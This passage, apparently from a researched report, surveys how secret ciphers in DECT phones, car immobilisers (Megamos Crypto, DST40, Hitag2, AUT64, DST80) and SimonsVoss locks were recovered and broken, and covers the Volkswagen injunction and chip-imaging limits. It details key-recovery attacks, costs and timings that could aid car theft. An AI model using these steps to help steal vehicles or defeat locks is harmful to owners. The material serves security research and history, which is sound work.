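NXP had gone to court over Crypto1. The DECT Forum, the manufacturers' association, worked with deDECTed.org instead, according to Gigaset's *FAQ*, a support page from a German phone maker. The industry and ETSI agreed on three steps:

- Step A keeps the old algorithms but makes encryption compulsory and changes the key at least every 60 seconds during a call.
- Step B replaces the authentication algorithm with DSAA2, which uses AES and takes random numbers from both sides, so that replaying one side's messages no longer works.
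- Step C replaces the DSC with DSC2. It uses AES with a 128-bit key to encrypt each frame's vector together with a counter, and the results serve as keystream.

Changing the key every 60 seconds limits an attacker to about 6,000 voice frames per key. Coisel and Sanchez's attack succeeded in only 3 per cent of simulations with 8,192 frames, but they recommended changing the key at least every 30 seconds until DSC2 was in use.

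ETSI's *DECT security technical review* (2017) called the old cipher, the DSC, weak and recommended DSC2 for new products. But because DSC2 needs new hardware or more processing power, ETSI judged the DSC with frequent key changes good enough for cheap voice phones. It warned that this judgement might change as computers improved. DSAA2 runs in software, so ETSI saw no excuse for leaving it out.

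Adoption has followed the same pattern. In *DECT Security Step B&C Certification Available* (2022), the DECT Forum announced that from January 2023 it would certify only products with both Step B and Step C. But in July 2026 the Forum's *Marketplace* listed 97 products under basic security and 18 under Step B, and had no category for Step C. All 18 Step B products had dates after the deadline. The list covers only products that makers submitted for testing, and the Forum had said in 2022 that a growing number of members were adding the new algorithms, so some phones may use DSC2 without being listed. There does not seem to be a public count of phones that use it. Gigaset offers Step B as a software update for its business base stations and says the timing of Step C is undecided.

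## Megamos Crypto: a car-key cipher and Volkswagen's injunction

Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Baris Ege recovered Megamos Crypto, a secret cipher in the keys of many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo cars, without photographing a chip. They took it from Tango Programmer, a commercial program that locksmiths use to make car keys. The program's makers may have imaged the chip themselves, but nobody has shown that they did. In 2013 this uncertainty helped Volkswagen persuade an English court to block the researchers' paper.

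The French company Thales designed the cipher in the mid-1990s, according to Communications of the ACM (2013), and licensed it to the Swiss chipmaker EM Microelectronic. EM sold its chips to Delphi Automotive, which built complete immobilisers for Volkswagen and many other carmakers. The researchers became interested because local police had told them that thieves sometimes stole cars in ways nobody could explain. The police suspected that the thieves were using "car diagnostic" devices that bypass the immobiliser.

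### Taking the cipher from a locksmith's program

EM's data sheets described the transponder's memory, commands and message format, but not the cipher, so many locksmith tools could read and write the memory but not complete an authentication. Tango Programmer, made by the Bulgarian company Scorpio-LK, could do both. When physically connected to the car's internal network, it could register a blank transponder without a genuine key present, and it used the cipher to speed this up. Verdult and Garcia name three other tools that contain the cipher: Tmpro2, MiraClone and AVDI. None of the four can extract a secret key from a transponder.

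Scorpio had protected its program against analysis. The code ran on a custom virtual machine, a processor that exists only in software, and included tricks to defeat debugging tools. The researchers used IDA Pro, a standard program for analysing software. They watched how the memory changed as the program ran and guessed the calculations in between. A clean-up routine then removed pointless jumps and calculations until the remaining instructions were simple enough to read as a cipher.

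Those meaningless calculations had the same purpose as dummy cells on a chip. But they were easier to find than dummy cells in a photograph of a circuit, because the researchers could watch the software run step by step.

### A 96-bit key in a 56-bit state

Megamos Crypto has a 96-bit key, twice as long as Crypto1's. Its registers are much smaller than the key:

- one linear feedback shift register with 23 cells
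- one register with 13 cells and non-linear feedback
- three registers with seven cells each

The registers have 57 cells in total. The 13-cell register always starts with a 0 in one cell, and no other part of the cipher affects it afterwards, so at any given step it can be in only 2^12 states and the whole cipher in only 2^56. An attacker can search through these states instead of the 2^96 keys, which is about a trillion times less work.

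The cipher adds 56 bits of the key to a 56-bit nonce from the car and calculates its starting state from the sum. The other 40 key bits enter one at a time over the next 40 steps. The car sends the nonce with 28 bits of the cipher's output as proof that it knows the key. If those 28 bits are correct, the transponder replies with the next 20 bits of output.

The transponder has no random number generator and never sends a nonce of its own, so anyone who has recorded a valid message from the car can replay it to the transponder as often as they like. The car's nonces may also be less random than they should be, because EM advised carmakers to choose numbers with more 0s than 1s. A long run of 1s could make the car and the transponder lose synchronisation.

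Two further weaknesses concern the stored key. The transponder accepts a new key only in six separate 16-bit blocks, so an attacker can change one block without changing the others. Verdult and colleagues also found that many transponders had unlocked memory or used a publicly known default PIN.

### Searching the states

The first attack works against every car with Megamos Crypto and needs two recorded exchanges. It starts from the state of the cipher just after the last key bit has entered. The transponder's reply contains 15 more bits of output from this point on, which the attacker can use to check guesses:

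- Of the 2^56 possible states, about 2^41 produce the right 15 bits.
- The attacker runs each of these backwards for 33 steps. Each step requires a guess at one key bit, which doubles the number of candidates, but a known output bit rules out half of them.
- Seven earlier steps have no known output, so the number of candidates grows to 2^48.
- Reversing the start-up calculation gives the other 56 key bits for each candidate. The second exchange contains 48 bits of output, enough on average to leave one key.

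Running the cipher backwards is harder than with Crypto1 because more of the feedback is non-linear. About 19 per cent of states have no predecessor and the same proportion have two, so the list of candidates does not grow on average.

The researchers simulated a circuit for this search and estimated its speed on COPACOBANA, a code-breaking machine with 120 FPGAs. Each FPGA has room for about 50 copies of the cipher, and each copy can test about 160 million states per second:

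- 120 × 50 × 160 million = 960 billion tests per second
- Each output bit halves the list, so the search takes about 2^57 tests in total.
- 2^57 ÷ 960 billion ≈ 150,000 seconds, or about 42 hours

A 12-terabyte table would reduce the work to 2^49 lookups, but the researchers thought this would be difficult on ordinary computers.

### Finding the key one block at a time

The second attack recovers the key one 16-bit block at a time and works only if the attacker can write to the transponder's memory. In the simplest version, the attacker records one exchange, overwrites one block of the key with a guess and replays the car's message. If the guess is wrong, the transponder does not reply. A block has only 65,536 possible values, and trying them all takes about 25 minutes, so all six take about two and a half hours.

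A faster version relies on the cipher adding the key to the nonce. Suppose a block contains 5,000 and the matching part of the recorded nonce is 200, for a sum of 5,200. The attacker sets the block to 0 and raises the nonce by one at each attempt. When that part of the nonce reaches 5,200, the sum is the same as before, so the transponder starts in the same state and accepts the recorded proof. The attacker has raised the nonce by 5,000, the original value of the block.

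This works for three of the blocks and gives 48 bits of the key. The attacker then tries all 2^15 values for another 15 bits and works out the remaining 33 from the recorded output, which takes a laptop less than a second. Verdult and colleagues carried out the whole attack in 30 minutes. They recovered keys from several cars of different makes and started the engines with a device that imitated the transponder.

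### Keys that were mostly zeros

The researchers then noticed that many of the recovered keys began with 32 zeros. Carmakers had apparently used only 64 of the 96 bits, probably to stay compatible with older immobilisers. One key, 000000000000010405050905 in hexadecimal, seemed to contain only about 24 bits of real variation, which allows roughly 17 million possible keys.

If the first 32 bits of a key are known to be zeros, an attacker can prepare a rainbow table in advance. The researchers calculated that a 1.5-terabyte table would let a laptop find such a key within minutes from two recorded exchanges. The code-breaking machine COPACOBANA could build the table in less than five days, and the same table would work for every car whose key began with 32 zeros.

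| Attack | What the attacker needs | Time to find the key | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the states | Two recorded exchanges | Under two days on 120 FPGAs (estimate) | A new cipher |
| Block by block | One recorded exchange and a transponder with writable memory | 30 minutes | Lock the memory and set a secret PIN |
| Weak keys | Two recorded exchanges and a key that begins with 32 zeros | A few minutes on a laptop, once the table exists (estimate) | Random keys |

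All three attacks require access to both the car and its key, as a parking attendant might have. The attacker does not have to be there when the owner starts the car. The attacker can read the transponder's ID from an inch away in less than a second. A device that transmits this ID can then collect messages from the car, and the attacker can later replay them to the real key to get the matching replies.

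Owners could block the second attack themselves by locking the memory. The researchers published software for this but held back the firmware that ran the complete cipher. To stop the first attack, carmakers would have to replace the cipher. Transponders with AES were already available, and the researchers estimated that a better chip would add at most a dollar to the cost of a car that could sell for over $50,000.

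### Had someone sliced the chip?

The researchers told EM about the weaknesses in November 2012 and planned to publish in August 2013 at the USENIX Security Symposium. Volkswagen heard about the paper on 23 May 2013 and sued in the High Court in London. By then Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham, so Volkswagen could bring the case in England.

Volkswagen alleged breach of confidence, so the court had to consider where the cipher in Tango Programmer had come from. According to a press report on dotat.at, the program had been on the internet since 2009. In the same report, the researchers said its makers had probably used "chip slicing", imaging the chip as Nohl's team had done with the Mifare Classic. But motorlaw's *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), a lawyer's summary of the judgment, describes chip slicing only as something Scorpio might have done.

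Robert Carolina, a lawyer, and Kenneth Paterson, a professor of information security, wrote an analysis of the judgment, which the legal blog barnoldlaw (2013) quotes. They report that the court heard an estimate of about €50,000 for reverse-engineering the chip, whereas Tango Programmer cost €1,000. The estimate suggests that a company selling locksmith software could have afforded the work, but it doesn't suggest that Scorpio paid for it.

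The judge, Mr Justice Birss, concluded that Volkswagen and Thales could probably show at trial that the cipher had not come from a legitimate source, though he did not infer this from the program's Bulgarian origin or the poor English on its website. He called the program's origins "murky" and criticised the researchers for making no effort to find out more. Carolina and Paterson were puzzled that he inferred misappropriation so quickly, and wrote that if he had stronger evidence, the published decision did not describe it. The ruling was preliminary, so it did not establish whether Scorpio had sliced a chip, paid someone else to do it or received a leaked specification.

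### Confidence and the right to take a product apart

The origin mattered because English law treated reverse engineering differently from a leak. The main precedent was a ruling by Jacob (1999), in *Mars UK Ltd v Teknowledge Ltd*, about machines that recognise coins. Mars had encrypted the data in its machines, and Teknowledge had worked out how to read and change it so that the machines would accept new coins. Mars argued that anyone who found the encryption should have realised that the contents were confidential.

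A claim for breach of confidence must meet three conditions. The information must be confidential, the recipient must have obtained it in circumstances that create a duty of confidence, and the recipient must have used it without permission to the owner's detriment. Jacob found that Mars failed on the first two. Anyone could buy the machine, and anyone with the right skills could read its contents. It made no difference that few people had those skills. A buyer was free to dismantle the machine to see how it worked and tell anyone about it.

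Jacob thought encryption showed only that the maker did not want people to look, and he doubted that even an explicit notice could take away the buyer's right to do so. He rejected Mars's argument, noting that it would apply equally to someone who picked a physical lock inside a product. By the same reasoning, a mesh over a chip or disguised gates would presumably not create a duty of confidence either.

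By this reasoning, someone who buys a car key may grind down its chip, photograph the gates and publish the cipher without breaching confidence, but publishing a design stolen from the manufacturer would be a breach. Jacob drew this distinction, explaining that the law of confidence stops people from skipping the work of reverse engineering.

This protection has limits. Mars still won its case on copyright and database rights, because Teknowledge had copied code and coin data into its own software. Jacob was also a single High Court judge, and according to motorlaw, lawyers disputed whether his view of confidence was right. Both sides in the Volkswagen case assumed in their arguments that it was, so Birss did not have to decide.

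The researchers would therefore probably have had a stronger defence if they had spent €50,000 on imaging the chip. According to Carolina and Paterson, Birss accepted that there were reasonably accessible ways for the researchers, or anyone else, to publish the algorithm without the owners' permission. But €50,000 might have looked expensive in an academic grant application, and the researchers had used a cheaper method.

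### The arguments over publication

A copy of an IPKat post, Rihanna tops' *Secrets on wheels* (2013), sets out both sides' arguments. Volkswagen and Thales, which joined the case as the algorithm's probable owner, wanted the researchers to remove only the parts of the paper that disclosed the algorithm. They argued that whoever wrote Tango Programmer had probably obtained the algorithm in breach of confidence and that the researchers should have realised this. Volkswagen also warned that publication would make it easier to steal millions of cars.

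The researchers replied that the algorithm was no longer confidential because the program was publicly available, wherever it had come from. They said the public had a right to know about weaknesses in security it relied on, especially as the industry and criminals already knew. They also considered the risk of theft unrealistic, since a criminal would need the car, its key and two days of computing. Removing the disputed parts would require a new peer review, and the paper would miss the conference.

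Under the Human Rights Act, a court should be slow to restrain publication before a trial unless the claimant will probably win. Birss found that Volkswagen and Thales met this test, and on 25 June 2013 he granted the injunction, allowing all but one of the cuts they had requested. He accepted that the danger could be overstated, but thought sophisticated gangs would use a new way of stealing cars if the researchers published one. He acknowledged the value of academic freedom but gave this risk more weight.

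He also strongly criticised the researchers' conduct. They said they had followed "responsible disclosure", but he called this a self-justification and "not the action of responsible academics". He thought they should have agreed to wait once they knew of Volkswagen's concerns.

Carolina and Paterson thought Birss had misunderstood the term "responsible disclosure". In security research, it means telling the manufacturer first and setting a fixed publication date, since otherwise the manufacturer has little reason to hurry. The usual period is six weeks for software and six months for hardware, and the researchers had given EM nine months. But EM was slow to react, and Volkswagen heard of the problem only in May. Birss accepted that this was not the researchers' fault.

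Fixed deadlines make more sense for software than for cars. A software company can release a patch in six weeks, but no carmaker could have replaced the immobilisers in millions of cars in six or nine months. The deadline could still have pushed EM to warn its customers sooner.

The University of Birmingham said it was disappointed by the decision but respected it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *English court delays publication of report on anti theft systems in cars* (2013). Carolina and Paterson feared that the ruling would discourage security research in Britain and make foreign researchers reluctant to work with British colleagues. Communications of the ACM doubted that Volkswagen would have won in the Netherlands, where NXP had failed to stop the Mifare Classic paper. Unlike Volkswagen, however, NXP could not point to a suspicious program as the source of the Radboud group's work.

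### What the injunction protected

Verdult still spoke at the conference in August 2013, but he could not discuss the flaw in the cipher. The paper appeared in August 2015 as a supplement to the 2013 proceedings. It describes the cipher's registers, feedback and start-up procedure, along with all three attacks, but the researchers deliberately left out the 20-input filter function. Without it, a reader cannot calculate the messages that the car and the transponder exchange. Neither the paper nor USENIX's accompanying note gives the terms on which the injunction ended.

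The injunction did not restore the cipher's secrecy. Tango Programmer had been available for four years, and anyone who could get past its protection could extract the cipher, including the function missing from the paper. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, objected that criminals could carry on as before. But motorlaw disagreed, arguing that Volkswagen and Thales now knew about the weakness and could fix it. That may have been true of new cars, but Verdult and colleagues thought only a complete redesign of the cipher would remove the central flaw. A redesign would not help cars already on the road unless someone replaced their immobilisers.

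The injunction did preserve a practical obstacle, because extracting the cipher from Tango Programmer took considerable skill and a published description would have spared thieves that work. Leaving out the filter function kept part of this obstacle in place after 2015. It most hindered people who could build an attack from a paper but could not analyse a protected program themselves, and it is hard to know how many car thieves fit that description.

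The obstacle mattered less for the faster attacks. According to barnoldlaw, weak keys and carmakers' handling of key updates were not at issue in the case. The two-and-a-half-hour version of the block attack can find the key without knowledge of the cipher, although a thief would still need a device that runs the cipher to imitate the original transponder. By 2015 the researchers understood that the manufacturer had taken measures against both attacks.

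## Other car keys and an electronic lock: different routes to the algorithm

Researchers recovered other secret car-key ciphers besides Megamos Crypto without photographing a chip's gates. They used experiments to fill in the missing details of a published diagram of one cipher, and they extracted two others from immobilisers, where they were stored as ordinary computer code. Another team photographed a custom chip from a German electronic door lock and found that the cipher was not on that chip.

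### DST40: completing a published diagram

Texas Instruments introduced its first transponder with a cipher in 1995. The cipher, DST40, protected car keys for Ford and other makes, and more than seven million Speedpass tags, which drivers used to pay for petrol at ExxonMobil stations.

Bono, Green and colleagues recovered Texas Instruments' cipher by black-box analysis in *Security Analysis of a Cryptographically-Enabled RFID Device* (2005). The company's software might have contained the cipher, but its licence prohibited reverse engineering. The researchers lacked the resources to probe the chip and also wanted to find out how little an attacker would need.

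The researchers started from a rough diagram that Ulrich Kaiser of Texas Instruments presented at a 2004 conference. It showed two 40-bit registers, one for the reader's challenge and one for the key. In each round, 16 small functions read bits from both registers, four middle functions combine the results, and a final function combines their outputs. The final output goes back into the challenge register, and after the last round the transponder sends 24 bits of that register as its response. The diagram did not show what the functions computed or which bits they read, and parts of it were wrong.

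A transponder reveals only the result of all its rounds together, so the researchers needed a way to see a single round. They bought transponders whose keys they could set themselves and did the following:

- They set the key to all zeros. The key register refills from the XOR of its own bits, so it stayed at zero and every round worked in the same way.
- They sent a challenge and recorded the response.
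- They listed the values that the challenge register could hold after one round and sent each of these as a new challenge.
- The right value put the transponder one round ahead of the first run, so it also finished one round ahead. Its response was the original one, shifted along.

According to the diagram, each round added one new bit, which gave two possible values, but neither produced a shifted response. When the researchers allowed for two new bits, at least one of the four possible values produced a shifted response, so the real chip had to be producing two bits per round. Following the register this way also showed that there were 200 rounds.

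They then worked out how the key register changes, which let them test other keys. To find the missing connections, they kept every bit fixed except two and tried all four combinations of those two. If both bits feed the same middle function, only that function's single output bit can change, so the round can have at most two different results. Three or four different results therefore mean that the bits feed different middle functions. By repeating this test many times, they sorted the bits into four groups, and they used a similar test to find the inputs of each small function. Most of these functions have five inputs, so they could get a complete table for each by trying all 32 combinations.

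Finding a key was then a matter of trying all 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. One FPGA board costing under $200 could test nearly 16 million keys per second:

- 1.1 trillion ÷ 16 million ≈ 69,000 seconds, or about 19 hours, to try every key
- 19 hours ÷ 16 boards ≈ 72 minutes, or about 36 minutes on average to find the right one

The 16 boards cost less than $3,500. An attacker needs only two responses from the transponder, and collecting them takes about a quarter of a second at close range. The researchers bought petrol with an imitation of their own Speedpass tag and started a 2005 Ford Escape with an imitation of its key.

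Bono and colleagues report that the system's designers had meant it to withstand a search of all the keys even by someone who knew the whole algorithm, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. The 40-bit key was too short to prevent such a search.

### Hitag2 and KeeLoq: ciphers already in public

NXP's Hitag2 dates from 1996 and stayed secret until 2007, when a working version of the cipher appeared online under the name I. C. Wiener, presumably a pseudonym. Verdult, Garcia and Balasch, in *Gone in 360 Seconds*, counted at least 34 makes and more than 200 models of car that used it. They compared their own attack of 2012 with earlier ones:

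| Attack | Exchanges recorded | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every key on one PC | 2 | About 4 years |
| Solving equations (2009) | 4 | 2 days |
| Trying every key on the COPACOBANA machine (2011) | 2 | Under 2 hours |
| Verdult and colleagues (2012) | 136 | Under 6 minutes |

Hitag2 resembles Crypto1 and has the same key length and register size. The 2012 attack uses two weaknesses in this design. The car's nonce is only 32 bits long, so 16 cells contain the same key bits at the start of every exchange. And in a quarter of cases the last 14 cells have no effect on the filter's output. An attacker can therefore guess 34 bits of the key and check the guess without knowing the other 14:

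- Of 136 exchanges, about 136 ÷ 4 = 34 allow a check against one bit of the car's message.
- Each check rules out about half of the wrong guesses, so 34 checks reduce 2^34 guesses to very few.
- The other 14 bits have only 16,384 possible values.

Recording the exchanges takes a minute, and the calculation takes less than five minutes on a laptop. The attacker can do this without the car key but needs its ID, because the cars tested ignored unknown transponders. The transponder also has to send the car a password. At least half of the cars tested had default or predictable passwords, and the researchers started the engines of more than 20 vehicles.

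Some carmakers had made the attack unnecessary. In most cars from one French manufacturer, anyone who could communicate with the transponder could read the secret key from its memory. In recent models of a Korean car, only 24 of the key's 48 bits seemed to vary.

Verdult and colleagues gave NXP six months' notice, and NXP, which had sued over Crypto1 four years earlier, worked with them on advice for its customers. They report that NXP had been urging carmakers for years to switch to AES.

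KeeLoq, a cipher for remote door controls and immobilisers, was also public before anyone published an attack on it, but accounts of how it became public are vague. *Dismantling the AUT64 Automotive Cipher* (Hicks, Garcia and Oswald) says it was reverse-engineered, but not whether from software or hardware. *Fuming Acid and Cryptanalysis* (Strobel, Driessen and colleagues) says only that it became public. Mathematical attacks followed in 2007 and 2008. In the most damaging attack, researchers obtained the system's master key by measuring a device's power consumption. With that key, an attacker could copy a remote control after eavesdropping on it from several hundred metres away.

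### AUT64 and DST80: the program in the car

In the next two cases, the car ran its copy of the cipher as a program on a small processor, so researchers did not need to photograph the transponder's gates.

The AUT64 cipher was used in the keys of Mazda, Ford and Proton cars from 1998, and later in remote controls for most Volkswagen Group cars. In 2016, researchers identified it in the Volkswagen remotes but described it only in outline. Two years later, Hicks and colleagues copied the program from a Mazda immobiliser with a standard programming device, disassembled it and published the whole cipher. They checked the cipher against the transponder's data sheet and their own version of the Volkswagen system. Their slides also list patents as a source.

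The key takes up 120 bits of memory. However, two of its three parts are permutations, meaning lists that give the order in which to rearrange 8 or 16 items. There are only 40,320 ways to order eight items, or about 2^15.3, although the key uses 24 bits to store one of them. The way the carmaker chose its keys reduced the number much further:

| What the attacker knows | Key bits left to search |
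|---|---|
| Only the length in memory | 120 |
| Two parts are permutations | 91.5 |
| The 8-item permutation must move each byte through all eight positions | 88.5 |
| The car calculates 32 bits from the transponder's public ID | 56.5 |
| Each manufacturer has only 16 of the 8-item permutations | 48.3 |

This leaves an attacker with about as many keys to try as Crypto1 has. The attack may be even easier in practice, because the two immobilisers the researchers examined had identical permutations. If all similar cars share them, an attacker can calculate a transponder's key from its ID alone, but two immobilisers are too few to establish that they do.

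The cipher itself also has weaknesses. The researchers could usually break an eight-round version within milliseconds on a laptop. But that attack needs the cipher's full output for messages the attacker chooses, and the Mazda system used 24 rounds and sent a shortened output.

Texas Instruments released DST80, its replacement for DST40, in 2008 with an 80-bit key, and the cipher stayed secret for 12 years. Wouters, Van den Herrewegen and colleagues (2020), in *Dismantling DST80-based Immobiliser Systems*, found it in the programs of Toyota, Kia and Hyundai immobilisers. The chip that Kia and Hyundai used had its read protection switched off. Toyota's was on, and the researchers got past it by briefly disturbing the chip's power supply. DST80 reuses the functions of DST40 unchanged, and these had been public since 2005, so the researchers could locate the new cipher by searching the code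 for them.

Texas Instruments could not control how well its customers protected these programs or how they chose their keys. Kia and Hyundai keys had only 24 unknown bits, which left about 17 million possibilities. Toyota calculated each key from the transponder's serial number, two other values that anyone could read, and three constants that were the same in every Toyota immobiliser that Wouters and colleagues analysed. Anyone who extracted the method and the constants could calculate the key of any such transponder they could read, so Toyota was in effect relying on another secret design instead of a secret key. The researchers suspect that Toyota did this to make it easier to add a new key to a car. They left the constants out of their paper at the manufacturers' request.

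After researchers discovered that Tesla's Model S still used DST40, more than a decade after that cipher's disclosure, Tesla brought out a new key fob with DST80. But the new fob's transponder could still run the old cipher with half of its 80-bit key, and Tesla had left the setting that controlled this unlocked. An attacker close to the fob could therefore find the two halves separately, which takes 2^40 + 2^40 = 2^41 trials instead of 2^80. COSIC, a research group at KU Leuven, reported that the attack needs two prepared tables of 5.4 terabytes each and takes about two seconds for each half. Tesla fixed the problem with a software update that let owners correct their own fobs.

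TechSpot's *Immobilizer security flaw leaves millions of Toyota, Hyundai, and Kia cars vulnerable* attributed the flaw to how carmakers had used DST80, not to the cipher itself, and reported that Toyota had acknowledged the vulnerability.

### SimonsVoss: a custom chip without a cipher

The German company SimonsVoss makes electronic locks that open with a battery-powered transponder instead of a mechanical key. By April 2012 it had installed a million of them, and its published customer list included prisons, airports and banks. Strobel and colleagues studied its 3060 G2 system in 2013. The lock and transponder exchanged 11 messages at each opening, and the researchers decided they could not work out the details by listening to them.

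The main chips in both devices were a custom chip commissioned by SimonsVoss, a standard microcontroller and a memory chip. The custom chip was an obvious place to hide a cipher, so the researchers opened several copies and photographed them. They found only 2,320 transistors available for logic and judged this too few for cryptography.

The researchers traced most of the chip's circuit and found no cipher in it. The circuit woke the microcontroller at intervals and handled the radio signals. The chip's size is weaker evidence that it held no cipher. A simple NAND gate usually takes four transistors, so the chip had room for about 580 gates. That is far too few for AES, but Crypto1 needs only about 400.

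The cipher therefore had to be in the microcontroller's program. The researchers opened that chip, disabled its read protection and copied the program. They disassembled it and checked their understanding by making the original devices output their memory contents during an exchange.

The program combined a modified version of DES, an old American standard cipher, with SimonsVoss's own function, which the researchers named the "obscurity function". The modified DES seemed strong apart from its short key, but the researchers could bypass it because of a mistake in how the lock chose its challenges.

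To check a transponder's answer, the lock calculated a temporary DES key using the obscurity function, then used 40 bits of that key as the random part of its next challenge. Anyone who started two exchanges in a row received those bits by radio. The bits had not been through the final DES step, so an attacker only had to undo the obscurity function, which was weaker than DES.

The obscurity function consists mostly of additions. When two binary numbers are added, carries move only to the left, so the last bit of the sum depends only on the last bits of the two numbers. An attacker can therefore work upward from the lowest bits instead of guessing them all at once. SimonsVoss had included a few operations that move bits the other way, but not enough to prevent this. The transponder's key was 128 bits long, but the lock derived it from a 64-bit value and public data. The lowest leaked bits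 depend on 30 of those 64 bits, seven of them linearly. The attacker tries all 2^23 combinations of the other 23, about 8.4 million, and solves linear equations for the seven.

The attacker needs the ID of a valid transponder and a few minutes near a lock. After three unfinished exchanges, the calculation took 3.4 minutes and left about 21 possible keys. After six, it took 0.65 seconds and left one key.

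A physical attack had wider consequences because every lock in an installation held the same four master keys, from which it could derive the key of any transponder. Copying one lock's memory took about 30 minutes and let an attacker imitate any transponder whose ID they knew. At several sites, the electronics of the main entrance lock faced the street.

SimonsVoss developed a software update that gave the locks a different source of random numbers, which stopped the radio attack. Preventing the physical attack required new hardware.

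### Comparing the routes

| Design | Kept secret | Route | Main flaw | From disclosure to a practical break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DST40 | 1995–2005 | Published diagram and black-box analysis | 40-bit key | Same paper |
| Hitag2 | 1996–2007 | Posted online | 48-bit key and too little change between exchanges | 2 years for a two-day attack, 5 for a six-minute one |
| KeeLoq | Until 2007 at the latest | Unclear | Shared master key | By 2008 |
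| SimonsVoss 3060 G2 | Until 2013 | Program copied from an opened microcontroller | Leaked internal bits | Same paper |
| Megamos Crypto | Mid-1990s–2015, filter still withheld | Locksmith's software | Internal state smaller than the key | Same paper |
| AUT64 | 1998–2018 | Program copied from an immobiliser | Predictable parts of the key | Same paper |
| DST80 | 2008–2020 | Programs copied from immobilisers | Predictable keys and an unlocked setting | Same paper |

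The last column makes secrecy look more fragile than it was. For entries marked "same paper", the researchers had finished their attack before they published the cipher, so the column does not measure how long an outsider would have needed. Hitag2 is a fairer test because the cipher was public before academics began to study it, and the first practical attack took about two years.

The table also leaves out designs that nobody has recovered, or that researchers examined and found no way to break. Strobel and colleagues think researchers would have broken more weak products if the work were faster and did not require so many skills, from opening chips to cryptanalysis. Secrecy probably delayed attacks on these products, but in most cases makers could have removed the main flaw by using longer or properly random keys.

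### The move to AES

Bono and colleagues recommended in 2005 that car keys use a standard, publicly examined algorithm such as AES. They expected this to make the chips more expensive and thought carmakers might need years to change over. By 2012 both Atmel and NXP were selling immobiliser transponders with AES at little extra cost. The new transponders were still partly secret, because their makers had not published the protocol surrounding the cipher, as Verdult and colleagues pointed out.

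AES with a random 128-bit key rules out the key searches that broke DST40 and Hitag2. AES alone would not have helped Toyota, whose keys anyone could calculate once they knew the method. Even with a random key, AES does not stop relay attacks on keyless cars, in which thieves pass radio messages between the car and the key in the owner's pocket, because the genuine key does the AES calculation.

Wouters and colleagues measured the power consumption of correctly configured DST80 transponders with random keys. From about ten measurements, they estimated that they could reduce the search from 2^80 keys to about 2^40. The information leaked while the chip was loading the key from memory, before the cipher had started, so an AES transponder that loaded its key in the same way could leak it too, though none of these researchers tested one.

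## Imaging newer chips: smaller features, automation and disguised gates

Nohl's team predicted in 2008 that the method they used on the Mifare Classic would also work on larger chips and on disguised ones. Chip features have since shrunk far below what their microscope could resolve, so the equipment now costs much more. However, software now does much of the work they did by eye. Published research supports their prediction for chip generations introduced up to about 2010, but there is little public evidence for newer chips.

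### The limit of visible light

Light waves spread out slightly at a lens, so two points that lie too close together blur into one. The smallest distance a microscope can separate is about

*d* = λ ÷ (2 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. In air the NA is always below 1. A drop of oil between the lens and the chip can raise it to about 1.4.

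| Light | Lens | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Green, 550 nm | In air, NA 0.9 | 306 nm |
| Green, 550 nm | In oil, NA 1.4 | 196 nm |
| Violet, 400 nm | In oil, NA 1.4 | 143 nm |

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or node, after a length, which in older nodes was roughly the size of the smallest features. Today the length is mostly a label, though features keep shrinking. A good optical microscope is close to its limit at the 180 nm node, and at 28 nm the details are several times too small for it to resolve at any magnification.

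A scanning electron microscope instead sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and can resolve details of a few nanometres, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. Electrons barely penetrate the chip, so an analyst still has to remove and photograph one layer at a time. Each picture also covers only a tiny area. Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) report in *SAMSEM* that imaging a chip often produces hundreds of gigabytes of pictures.

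In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) surveyed 187 papers on reverse-engineering hardware. They put the cost of preparation and imaging equipment in the millions of dollars, compared with about $1,000 for the Mifare Classic. Most of the imaging papers that name a node deal with 180 nm to 28 nm, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four deal with the next type of transistor, introduced around 2012, and none with the type that followed it around 2022.

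The survey covers only public research. Companies and intelligence agencies may be further ahead. In *HAWKEYE*, Leander, Paar and colleagues note that several firms sell netlist recovery as a service. But they also describe how researchers investigating TETRA, a radio system with secret ciphers, avoided imaging. Those researchers were confident they had found a chip containing the ciphers, but extracted the ciphers from software instead because that took much less time and money.

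### X-rays and the 4-nanometre image

X-rays pass through a chip, so they can show all its layers without anyone removing them, but no X-ray lens can focus finely enough. Ptychography avoids the lens by moving the sample through the beam in tiny steps while a detector records how the X-rays scatter at each step. The areas the beam hits at neighbouring steps overlap, which gives a computer enough information to calculate a sharp image. Repeating this from many angles produces a three-dimensional image.

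In 2017 the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reached a resolution of 15 nm. Its researchers then found that their X-ray beam was wobbling slightly, so they replaced each long exposure with many short ones and sorted these by the beam's position before adding them together. This improved the resolution to 4 nm in 2024, the finest published for a chip. The sample came from a 7 nm processor, which eeNews Europe's *4nm 3d chip x ray sets world record* identifies as a commercial AMD product.

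The sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and the researchers had to cut it out of the processor. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours, and that an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory reduce this to one. A circle 5 micrometres across has an area of about 20 square micrometres, so covering one square millimetre, the size of the Mifare Classic chip, would take about 50,000 samples:

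- 50,000 × 40 hours = 2 million hours, or about 230 years
- 50,000 × 1 hour = 50,000 hours, or nearly six years

Crypto1 takes up about 400 gate equivalents, or roughly 1,600 transistors. Advanced chips hold more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so Crypto1 would cover at most about 16 square micrometres on one. It could fit inside a single sample, though the attacker would first have to know where to cut.

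The institute has also imaged a flat piece of a 16 nm chip at 18.9 nm resolution without cutting out a tiny sample. The method illuminates the chip at an angle, which leaves gaps in the data. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) notes that features remain ambiguous, especially in depth.

All these images needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Laboratory instruments have coarser resolution. *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits* (2022) describes one that showed 160 nm features in six layers of a chip, and *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports a resolution of about 77 nm.

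### From images to a netlist

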